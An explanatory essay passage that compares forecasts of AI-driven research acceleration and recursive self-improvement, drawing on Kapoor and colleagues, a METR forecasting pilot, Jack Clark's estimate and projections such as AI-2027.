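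Kapoor and colleagues expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and take AI's automation of its own research seriously. Their main claim is that the speed of human and organisational change will determine how quickly AI transforms society. They see bottlenecks such as slow clinical trials as problems to work on, perhaps by testing drugs in simulation or reforming regulation. Their main claim extends the view in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute in which Narayanan and Kapoor compared AI with electricity and the internet. But a system could greatly exceed its builders even if slow adoption left hospitals and courts largely unchanged, unless it needed those institutions for the experience it learned from.

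### What forecasters expect

Forecasts of an acceleration differ partly because they concern different events. In a pilot study that METR published in August 2025, AI experts and superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) estimated the chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029. Effective compute combines the amount of computing with the efficiency of the algorithms. The median expert gave 20% and the median superforecaster 8%, according to Cunningham and colleagues. METR later found faster progress at Anthropic. It used a different measure, but the finding makes a large acceleration look more likely than it did in 2025.

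In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, estimated a 60% chance that an AI system would be able to build its own successor autonomously by the end of 2028. He has seen unpublished evidence, but he also has a stake in the company's success. Such a system would not necessarily start an explosion. If the returns to research are below 1, it could build its successor without human help and still take longer over each further doubling.

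Some people expect a much faster outcome. Whitfill and Wu cite two essays by former OpenAI researchers that project superintelligence through recursive self-improvement. *AI-2027* projects it by 2027, and *Situational Awareness* by the end of the decade. Thorstad refers to an older survey of highly cited AI researchers, in which the median respondent gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2050. A forecast of when human-level AI will arrive doesn't cover what happens afterwards. METR's question about growth in effective compute is more relevant, but if growth tripled by 2029, that could be either a temporary spurt or the start of an explosion.
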